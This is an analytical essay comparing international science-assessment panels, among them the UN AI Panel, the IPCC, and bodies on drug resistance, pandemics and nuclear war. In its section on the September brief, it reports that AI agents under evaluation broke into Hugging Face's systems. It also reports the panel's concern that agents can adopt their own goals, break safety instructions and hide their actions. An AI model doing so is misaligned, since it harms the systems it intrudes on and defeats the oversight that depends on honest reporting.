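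The panel said it does not know whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic. It has listed more than 40 types of governance measure, from laws to company pledges, but has little evidence on how well they work. The resolution bars it from covering military uses of AI, so it left out autonomous weapons.

In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability or level of confidence. IPCC authors would have had to state how sure they were. The AI panel also comes closer to recommending policies than the IPCC usually does, calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists. That may be right, but sceptics are likely to be suspicious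 because the panel itself belongs to the UN.

The first full report should come out in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to CADE, a digital policy project.

### The September brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, within three months of its previous publication. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief.

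The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for countries acting together against threats to peace.

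A panel with IPCC-style approval would have struggled to publish anything like this so quickly, because the incident involved an American company and the United States had voted against appointing the panel's members. But publishing quickly meant releasing the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also used an investigation of one incident to draw broad conclusions about how companies train agents, although it did discuss the incident alongside wider research.

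### Did the panel forget who makes AI?

*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report, comparing it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems work towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept at least the idea that someone designs the system. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

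Salvaggio worries that this wording hides who is responsible, and that governments without their own AI experts will copy it into policy. The panel wrote, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Salvaggio responds that companies strengthened this habit by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then chose to release the chatbots. The IPCC, by contrast, has repeatedly told readers that human activity causes global warming. The AI panel's report also contains little about the people who label training data and moderate content.

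The complaint about the definition is fair, but the panel was less evasive in the rest of the report. It wrote that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio also quotes with approval a passage in which the panel described design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

The comparison with climate also gives the IPCC slightly too much credit. The IPCC attributes climate change to human activity in general, and when its authors grouped emissions by countries' income, governments argued over the graph. There is no doubt that people build AI systems, so it would be more useful to know which decisions led to which harms, and a panel that doesn't need government approval is freer to say. The September brief names OpenAI in its title and points to both training methods and poor security.

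Sometimes it is necessary to describe what an AI system does, too. If agents break into another company's computers while pursuing a goal nobody meant to give them, readers need to know that, and also who trained the agents and who failed to contain them.

### How much say should governments have?

The three bodies differ most in what they let governments do:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
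|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Experts elected by governments choose the authors | The UK government chose the chair; governments name advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| How often it reports | Every five to eight years, with special reports in between | Yearly, with occasional updates | Yearly, with briefs when needed |
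| Scope | Climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Link to negotiations | Informs the UN climate talks and their global stocktake | No formal link; presented at AI summits | Reports to the Global Dialogue, which negotiates no treaty |

In 2024, before the UN AI Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do everything people wanted. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but involving them slows the work and can weaken the text. A broad report appeals to more countries but gives them more to argue about. Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable kind, but it leaves out much of what AI companies know.

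One proposal has two tracks. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and governments would write broad reports together over several years. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text. The proposal considers the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes as hosts for this second body, and describes drawbacks with each. The two bodies could share advisers and sign a formal agreement, but neither would have to wait for the other.

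Pouget and colleagues also warned against having scientists run a UN panel without much involvement from governments. The UN already has a roughly similar body for radiation. The General Assembly appoints its scientific committee, and governments review the committee's drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing economic benefits and safety standards. They argued that a similar panel for AI might say too little about the worst risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

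The UN built a panel close to this, with an even smaller role for governments. The fear about content has proved only partly right. The panel covered seven areas, from agriculture to child safety, in fewer than 50 pages, so it gave the risks of advanced AI less space than the Safety Report did. But it did not play them down, and its first brief was almost entirely about them.

The weakness in legitimacy looks more serious. The preliminary report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. A government can therefore ignore an unwelcome finding without contradicting itself, which is harder to do with a summary it has approved.

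Government approval might not have won over the United States, though, since the country approved the IPCC's 2018 summary without endorsing the findings. At an approval session, American delegates could also have held up passages on the concentration of computing power or the conduct of American companies. The main argument for keeping governments out is speed, and the panel has worked quickly, publishing a preliminary assessment and a brief within seven months of first meeting.

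The trade-off is less clear for developing countries, which can use the IPCC's approval sessions to challenge its authors. On the AI panel, members from Uganda and Burkina Faso have the same formal say as the Americans from the first draft. That may well be more valuable than having a lone delegate at an all-night session. But these members don't speak for their governments, so their ministries miss the contacts and understanding that Pouget and colleagues think officials gain from helping to write a report.

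The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a possible middle way, in which experts write the annual report and an advisory council reviews it and adds footnotes. If governments sat on the council, they could record objections without being able to change the findings, much as the Irish representative did with the Safety Report. The UN panel writes its own rules, so it could still try a version of this for the 2027 report.

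The Safety Report has continued, so Pouget and colleagues' second track exists. Bengio leads it and co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cited the Safety Report several times. This makes coordination easy, but it also makes agreement between the two weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them. Pouget and colleagues had warned that if the UN relied too heavily on the independent report, some governments might feel excluded and reject the UN's findings.

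## Panels for drug resistance, pandemics, nuclear war and catastrophic risk as a whole

When the UN set up its AI panel, it gave governments no role in the text of the reports. Four international agencies have faced the same choice about a panel on drug-resistant infections. They first proposed a body much like the IPCC, then removed governments from the plan, and had still not launched the panel by November 2026. The UN also has scientists studying the effects of nuclear war. Many expert committees work on pandemics, but there is no equivalent of the IPCC. One proposal would put all these dangers under a single panel.

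### Drug resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Overuse of these drugs in people and farm animals speeds it up. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites a study that attributed 1.27 million deaths a year directly to resistance, and a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 4.9 million deaths with some link to it.

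Drug resistance resembles climate change more closely than AI or pandemics do. It builds up over years, it has millions of sources, and most research on it is public. Much of the harm from an unnecessary antibiotic prescription falls on strangers, as does much of the harm from burning petrol. But resistance involves many combinations of germ and drug, so nobody can add it up in a single unit, as they can add up emissions in tonnes.

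A UN advisory group recommended an expert panel on drug resistance in 2019. WHO consulted governments on the panel's terms the following year, but dropped the idea when they could not agree. The UN General Assembly revived it in September 2024, inviting WHO, UNEP, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health to create the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance during 2025. The panel would help governments get and use scientific evidence from medicine, farming and the environment. The Assembly told the agencies to use existing resources, so the panel began without a budget of its own.

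### What the designers learned from the IPCC

Balasegaram (2025), in *A new panel could be our best weapon against drug resistance*, described the planned body as "modeled loosely" on the IPCC. Its designers studied the IPCC in detail. Scientists met in Lagos in April 2025 to review the record of earlier panels. Hughes wrote a report on the IPCC for the meeting, and Boston University hosts it online.

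Hughes's main advice is to work out who will act on the findings and involve those people from the start. Officials who review an IPCC draft have to learn the subject and agree on a national position, so the report has some effect before it comes out. It matters which officials are involved, because the IPCC's national contact points vary in how much authority they have over the rest of government. Most work in environment departments, climate departments or weather offices. A panel on drug resistance would have a similar problem if its contacts were all in health ministries, because a different ministry oversees farming.

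Hughes also recommends that whichever body negotiates the international response be formally required to take account of the findings, as the Paris Agreement's stocktake now is. The drug resistance panel would share its work with the General Assembly and the agencies' governing bodies, but none of them would have to respond.

Hughes warns that paying for travel does not by itself give poorer countries equal participation. For much of the IPCC's history, each working group had a co-chair from a developed country, whose government paid for the group's technical staff and housed nearly all of them. That country's scientific networks therefore had the most influence. Authors in richer countries often had research assistants, while some from poorer countries had none and dropped out as the work increased. Their names stayed on the chapters, so an author list can make an assessment look more international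 than it was.

Some of the IPCC's remedies would be cheap to copy. It runs training sessions for delegates before meetings, and two of its working groups have attached junior "chapter scientists" to author teams to help with the work and learn how to do it. Developing countries also asked the IPCC early on to treat climate change as a question of development as well as physics. The equivalent for drug resistance would be to study people who can't get antibiotics or clean water as well as people who take too many antibiotics.

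Hughes has studied the IPCC since 2008 and draws on more than 40 interviews, so this account is good evidence of how the organisation works. It is weaker evidence that copying the IPCC's practices would change how anyone prescribes antibiotics. Hughes leaves open the main design question, whether the panel should be intergovernmental, saying this is necessary only if governments are the main users of its findings.

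### From an assembly of governments to 30 experts

*Designing an AMR Scientific Panel* (Amuasi, 2025) places the IPCC at one end of a spectrum and the One Health High-Level Expert Panel at the other. The scientists on that panel advise the same four agencies directly, rather than through governments, on diseases that involve people, animals and the environment.

The agencies' first draft, in 2025, leaned towards the IPCC model and included a plenary of governments and experts. ESCMID, the European society for specialists in infectious diseases, objected in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the UN General Assembly knew about the IPCC and had still asked for an independent panel.

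The second draft, in November 2025, removed the plenary. A committee of 30 experts, serving as individuals, would make the decisions, and governments would only be observers. In a joint statement, *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, organisations and individuals who had followed the process welcomed this as a clear step towards an expert-led panel but thought the structure was still inadequate.

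The most detailed criticism came from the South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025). The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, accepted that the new design was simpler. But it objected that observers would have to pay their own costs, so poorer governments would have less chance to influence the work programme. The draft provided for one in-person and one remote meeting a year, and the South Centre wanted people to be able to join both online.

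It also raised concerns about the four agencies' influence. Each would have a seat on the expert committee, and together they would run the secretariat, which would draft the work programme and choose the first 30 experts. The committee would then elect new members from a shortlist that the secretariat and the committee's chairs had drawn up. Removing governments would therefore not make the experts fully independent, because much of the influence would pass to UN officials, who have their own programmes to defend.

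Munoz Tellez and Chiara (2025), in *Designing an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action on Antimicrobial Resistance*, argue that a fair panel should not only give seats to poorer countries but also correct imbalances in the evidence. The draft gave the panel four jobs: assessing evidence, looking out for new threats, sharing information and promoting tools for policymakers. Training is a main function of the UN's biodiversity panel, but the draft did not make it one for this panel.

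### A year late

The agencies planned to launch the panel on 10 December 2025, at the UN Environment Assembly. They held an event that day, but the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies* describes the event's purpose as advancing "discussions on the establishment" of the panel. Nine months later, Poirier's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) still called the panel "forthcoming" and listed stable funding among the things it would need.

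In November 2026 the Global Strategy Lab, a research group in Toronto, wrote in *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) that the agencies would establish the panel "later this year". The agencies had written the panel's terms of reference and its rules on choosing members and on conflicts of interest, and the Lab was asking scientists which topics the panel should assess first. Ministers were due to discuss drug resistance in Abuja from 6 to 8 December. Fletcher reports that the UN bodies responsible face budget cuts and only about a tenth of national plans on resistance have enough money.

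The UN's new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution did follow the IPCC model. Governments created it in June 2025 and met in Geneva the following February to settle its rules, elect its officers and decide where to put its secretariat. IPEN's *UN chemicals panel talks end with little progress* attributes the poor result to procedural disputes and geopolitical rivalries. The session ended without a date for resuming, according to OceanCare's *Science Sidelined*. Both organisations campaign against pollution and had hoped for more, but the panel can't assess anything until governments agree on its rules.

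An expert-led panel avoids that kind of deadlock, but the delay over drug resistance shows that it can still be held up. The UN AI Panel's members were in place within six months of the resolution that created it. The General Assembly had set the main terms of that panel itself, whereas for drug resistance it left them to four agencies that each answer to their own governing body. This probably explains some of the difference in speed.

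### Pandemics have many advisers

In October 2020 a workshop of the biodiversity panel proposed a high-level intergovernmental council on pandemic prevention. It would have given governments the best evidence on emerging diseases, identified high-risk places and pointed out gaps in research. Nobody has created the council, but the One Health panel, which France and Germany proposed that November, started work in 2021.

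Health has no shortage of panels. Edwards and Goh, in *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, started from a list of 30 and found 17 worth considering as models. Several already do part of what an IPCC for pandemics would do:

| Body | Set up | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee | 2016 | Oversees WHO's emergencies programme |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | 2018 | Judges how ready the world is for a health crisis |
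| One Health High-Level Expert Panel | 2021 | Advises four agencies on links between human, animal and environmental health |
| Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens | 2021 | Advises WHO on how outbreaks begin |

These bodies do different jobs. The oversight committee, for example, reports to the World Health Assembly on how well WHO handles emergencies, which is closer to an audit than to a scientific review. None of them regularly assesses all the research on pandemics and submits the assessment to governments for approval.

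The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, does not set up a scientific panel. It provides for a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the countries that join. The conference can create subsidiary bodies, so it could add a panel later.

The climate panel was set up before the climate treaty, but starting with a panel probably would not have made the pandemic talks much easier. The hardest dispute was over what countries should get in return for sharing samples of dangerous germs. It was about who gets the vaccines, which a better review of the research would not have settled, and negotiators left the details to a later annex.

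### Why outbreaks are harder to assess

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. A panel with the IPCC's eight-week comment period would still have been collecting comments in late February. During a crisis, governments need a small group that can meet within a day. An IPCC-style panel would be more useful between crises, when it could assess questions on which research accumulates slowly enough for a long review, such as whether closing borders works, how often laboratories have accidents, or which kinds of monitoring catch new diseases early.

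The country where an outbreak begins controls most of the early evidence. WHO's advisory group on origins reported in June 2025 that China had not provided genetic sequences from hundreds of early COVID-19 patients, or all the information the group had requested about animals in the markets and work in Wuhan's laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. Climate scientists have an easier time because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a government can't hide it from instruments in other countries.

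Line-by-line approval would give the affected country a second chance to obstruct, because it could probably delay an unwelcome finding until the finding mattered much less.

Some findings about pandemics are also dangerous to publish. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American biosecurity board first asked the teams to leave out key details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. An assessment could add to the danger even if it contained nothing new, because good reviewers gather scattered results, judge which ones are reliable and identify what is missing. Their work is useful to someone planning an attack as well as to a vaccine designer.

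A pandemic panel could not follow the IPCC in publishing all its drafts and comments, so outsiders would have to take part of its reasoning on trust. It could reduce this problem by covering only policy and natural outbreaks, but then it would say little about engineered pandemics, which worry many people who study catastrophic risk.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

Ireland and New Zealand led the effort to create the UN's Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which the General Assembly established in December 2024 through resolution 79/238. In the earlier committee vote, 144 countries voted in favour and 30 abstained. Only Britain, France and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons, voted against.

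In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 21 members of the UN panel on nuclear war. Their mandate is to assess the local, regional and planetary effects of a nuclear war in the days, weeks and decades afterwards. They must cover the climate, the environment and radiation, and the consequences for health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. Their report is due in 2027, for the General Assembly session that opens in September. The UN last carried out a study of this kind in 1988.

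Governments won't approve the panel's text, and the panel resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation more than the IPCC. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) treats that committee as the template for later science panels. The General Assembly created the committee in 1955 and pays for it from the regular UN budget, and 31 member states nominate its scientists. Velasco and colleagues think that leaving safety standards to other bodies has preserved trust in the committee's findings during periods of international tension, but note that a body with such a fixed mandate can be slow to take up new issues.

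The nuclear war panel has a narrower job than the IPCC. It has to assess what would happen after a war, but not how likely one is or how to prevent it, and its subject doesn't change every few months as AI does. Experts still disagree about the answer. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a regional war in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for years.

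The panel may not be able to settle the dispute, because nobody can run the experiment. It could still work out how much of the gap between estimates comes from assumptions about what burns in a modern city and how high the smoke rises. That would help governments more than choosing a single estimate.

Britain argued that everyone already knows a nuclear war would be devastating. This is a reasonable point about countries with nuclear weapons, whose leaders are unlikely to change their plans because of a new estimate. It is less convincing for countries without them. A country that imports most of its grain would want to know whether a war on another continent could cut off its food, and for how long. It could use the report to plan food reserves, even if the report does nothing for disarmament.

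### One panel for every catastrophe?

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, would go much further by creating an Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, modelled on the IPCC. Governments would be members, and experts would assess for them what is known about the main dangers to humanity.

A single panel could compare risks, which would help a finance minister choose between funding vaccine factories and AI safety. Separate reports that each present their own subject as urgent are little help with that choice. A joint panel could at least require its contributors to use the same definition of a catastrophe, the same period and the same words for probability. The comparison would still be rough, because historical records provide some evidence of how often natural pandemics occur, but there has never been a war with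 large nuclear arsenals on both sides.

It could also study interactions between the risks, which specialist panels tend to miss. Many victims of the 1918 flu died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the virus, so widespread antibiotic resistance could make another flu pandemic much deadlier. The UN AI Panel said it did not know how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic. That question needs both biologists and computer scientists, and neither an AI panel nor a health panel is obviously the right body to study it. The idea also fits Beard and Kemp's advice to ask how much each process adds to the danger.

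A panel on catastrophic risk as a whole would be difficult because these risks have no common literature, cause or set of negotiators. The IPCC also combines very different fields, from the physics of clouds to the economics of carbon taxes, but they all deal with the same process. A study of missile accidents and a study of hospital infections have almost nothing in common.

One team can clearly write a report that covers very different risks. Governments already compare such risks at home. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, rates both floods and terrorist attacks by likelihood and impact. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* that covered nuclear war, pandemics, AI and severe climate change, among other risks. But RAND wrote for the US government and did not have to get 195 governments to agree on the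 wording.

No single group of negotiators deals with all catastrophic risks, which is the more serious problem. IPCC reports go to the UN climate talks. A report on all catastrophic risks would go to health ministers, defence ministers and technology regulators, each of whom could ignore most of it. Approval would also be harder, because a nuclear power that disliked one paragraph on its arsenal could hold up the whole summary, including the parts on vaccines. Governments have already failed to agree on rules for a panel on chemicals, which is a much smaller subject.

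Comparing risks and studying their interactions therefore doesn't require a panel that covers everything. A small group could put the separate panels' findings on a common scale and study the links between them. It could report to the General Assembly, or to the offices that compile national risk registers, whose staff already have to weigh one disaster against another. Such a group would depend on the specialist panels, and so far there is no pandemic panel.

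## Fast-moving evidence, company secrets, expert disagreement and worst cases

A panel that reviews research and reports what experts agree on works best when the evidence changes slowly, anyone can read it, and most experts interpret it in the same way. Climate science comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but AI and some parts of pandemic research don't. IPCC authors may also say little about the worst outcomes because they have to agree on every finding, a weakness that would matter more in a panel on catastrophic risk.

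### Keeping up with AI

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and should end in late 2029. Even climate research can move faster than that. The sixth assessment used illustrative scenarios of future emissions that start in 2015. Other researchers have since developed new ones, and in May 2026 the IPCC said it would consider them in the seventh assessment. Until then, the scenarios in the latest IPCC report will leave out more than a decade of real events. This is inconvenient, but the main findings about warming still hold.

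Findings about AI can be out of date before they are published. Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3, which beat earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Before the report came out at the end of January, Bengio added a note about o3, admitting that many experts had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

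The UN AI Panel's figures also became outdated quickly. In July 2026 the panel reported that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, just below the panel's range (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

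Publishing more often helps, and both AI panels put out short updates between their main reports. The price is less outside review.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Bengio described three conditions that could lead people to lose control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. This description will probably still be useful after the models involved are obsolete, whereas test scores go out of date within months. A panel could keep a dated list of scores online and reserve its yearly report, with full outside review, for explanations that last. It could also write conditional findings, such as which safeguards would stop working once AI agents can understand and plan around them.

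New panels can start faster than the IPCC did. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI website, notes that ten years passed between a 1980 meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria, to discuss warming and the IPCC's first report. The UN AI Panel published ten months after the General Assembly created it.

### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

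About 50,000 climate papers come out each year, by the IPCC's count, and outsiders can check most of the work. In AI, companies control much of the data and employ most of the people who could interpret it. The essay on the OECD's website reports that the share of new AI PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, when more than 70% went into industry. It also cites a review that found major developers publish almost nothing about how their products affect people.

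An AI panel can't see much of what it is supposed to assess. It may not know what a company's unreleased models can do, what customers use the released ones for, or which safety tests the company ran but chose not to publish.

A week after the UN panel released its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused it of ignoring its own warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel relied heavily on developers, and on organisations close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, including test scores and the doubling time for tasks. In their view, the panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then use the results without explaining how it corrects for the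 problem.

This criticism is right about the method, though the panel had few alternatives. The best-known estimates of the doubling time come from METR, which doesn't build models but needs companies' cooperation to test the newest ones. The panel could at least have told readers in which direction each source was likely to be biased. A company has reason to exaggerate its model's abilities and play down its dangers, so a high mathematics score may overstate what the model can do, while a reassuring safety test may understate the risk.

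The most direct remedy is to let outside evaluators examine the models. Developers already give some evaluators access before a release, usually under agreements that protect confidential information. How much a panel could rely on the results depends on the terms of access and on who pays for the evaluation. An evaluator who chooses the tests, can see how the company trained the model, and can publish without permission provides much better evidence than one who gets a week with the finished product. Even if the terms are good, the company may be able to withdraw them after an unwelcome report, and a UN panel could not prevent this because only governments can make access a legal duty.

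Researchers can also test open models, which anyone can download, without asking the developer. These models usually trail the best private ones, so they are a poor guide to the latest capabilities. They are more useful for studying how training affects behaviour, because other researchers can repeat the experiment.

Incidents are another source of evidence. According to the UN, Qinghua Lu, a member of its panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems partly through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies had evidence of what had happened. But many failures have no outside victim, and a panel would hear about those only if developers had to report them.

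None of this would give an AI panel a public record like the IPCC's. It would therefore help to state whether the evidence for each important finding came from the developer alone, an evaluator working with the developer, or researchers who needed nobody's permission. A minister could then see when a claim about an unreleased model comes entirely from the company selling it.

### How independent is the UN AI Panel?

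At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres called the panel the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Tucker and colleagues respond that the panel has not shown that it is independent of either companies or governments.

On governments, they point to how the UN appointed the members and to the deadline set by the Global Dialogue. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter the text and whether the panel sets its own agenda. The doubt about filtering seems exaggerated, since the members alone decide what goes into their reports. The doubt about the agenda has more force, because a fixed deadline and a broad mandate both limit what 40 part-time experts can study.

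The UN panel has named its donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the European agency, with a standing committee that can make members step aside from a topic.

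This would be cheap, and there is a good case for going further than the IPCC, because an AI researcher is more likely than a climate scientist to hold shares in a company whose value depends on one paragraph. Other proposals are to pool the donations, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and to put a firewall between the panel and the UN technology office that houses its secretariat.

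Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's priorities. They think it featured advanced AI and catastrophic risk prominently and covered the harms of existing systems more thinly, which matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose or ranked its topics, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. As a result, they say, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who sat on the panel.

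The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, and the site that published their article has taken money from the Omidyar Network, which also funds the panel. Disclosing these connections doesn't make the article less persuasive, which is a fair argument for the kind of disclosure the critics are asking for.

### Summarising research and forming a consensus

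Panels modelled on the IPCC do two different jobs. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes evidence synthesis, which means gathering and weighing existing research, from consensus formation, the process by which experts come to agree on what the research shows. A synthesis can report existing agreement but can't produce it where experts are still divided.

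Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy but thinks its team already has enough to do. The AI summits won't produce a scientific consensus either, because they are too political. At the first summit in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

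Bommasani proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. To be legitimate, a consensus process has to include real experts and be easy for scientists to join. To be credible to outsiders, it also has to rest on evidence and be free of coercion. Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials:

- a standing working group that would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference
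- a special track for papers that help experts to agree, such as surveys of scientists and analyses of conflicting evidence
- live debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after the conference

Experts would first try to agree on narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable or which measurements should decide whether a law applies to a model. Both questions depend heavily on technical knowledge, and regulators already need answers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models using methods that reflect "the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

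Bommasani expects some researchers to object that AI experts disagree too much. Some predict that AI will replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with opposing forecasts can still agree on how to measure progress or reduce uncertainty. For example, the Safety Report found that experts disagreed about the danger of companies letting anyone download their models, but broadly accepted that the right question was how much risk a release adds to what already exists.

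Company influence is a bigger problem for the proposal. NeurIPS gets much of its funding from the industry, and many attendees work for AI companies. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That may not be enough, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, but a consensus on which models a law should cover would affect the employers of a large share of attendees.

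Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN created its panel. The distinction between the two jobs matters more now that the panel exists, because its 40 members can agree among themselves without the rest of the field agreeing. Regular surveys at NeurIPS and other conferences would show how closely the panel's views match those of the researchers whose work it summarises. The surveys would also need to include economists, biologists and social scientists, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of labour markets or viruses.

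### When the average misleads

AI experts disagree by decades about when the most important changes will come. In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050. That November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The two groups answered different questions, and the second published after another six months of rapid progress, but neither difference explains most of the gap.

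The wording of a question alone can shift experts' forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date for the same odds was 2116, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks. The forecasts are now old, but the gap between them is a reason to distrust any single number.

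The same researchers were divided about extinction. The median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but between 38% and 51% gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance. If half of a group puts a risk at 1% and the other half at 19%, the average is 10%, which nobody in the group believes. A government that planned for 10% would miss the most useful fact, which is that experts hold two incompatible views and one of them must be badly wrong.

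Instead of averaging expert opinions, a panel could set out the main positions, how many experts hold each, what evidence they rely on, and which result would change their minds. For example, it could use Bengio's three conditions for loss of control to divide that question into parts. Two experts might agree that current training can produce misaligned goals and that agents will soon have the skills to pursue them, but disagree about whether companies can contain those agents. They would then know which experiment to run next.

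The General Assembly asked the UN panel to report on disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues found that its preliminary report gave only a common position and a note that "no member endorses every point". They want the panel to present competing views and state its confidence in each finding, as IPCC authors do.

Publishing disagreement also has risks. Opponents of climate policy spent years persuading the public that scientists were divided when they largely agreed, and an AI company could use a panel's account of expert disagreement to do the same. Politicians could also pick whichever view suited them. A panel can limit the damage by reporting how widely experts hold each position and giving fringe views less space than common ones. But hiding a real split only delays the problem, because critics will find the dissenters and the panel will look dishonest.

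### Counting the degrees in IPCC reports

Experts disagree most about AI's extreme risks, and Bommasani warns that a consensus process tends to play those risks down. The evidence for that tendency comes mostly from climate change.

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, checked whether the IPCC gave each level of warming as much attention as its probability deserved. They used a computer to count every mention of a temperature, such as "3°C", in the full text of the three main reports of the fifth assessment and the special reports published up to 2020. They then compared the counts with published estimates of how much the planet would warm at different concentrations of carbon dioxide in the air.

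At 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios without strong climate policy reach by 2100, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds. Such warming accounted for just over 10% of the temperature mentions in the reports. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability but accounted for less than 1% of the mentions. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because one of the reports was devoted to it.

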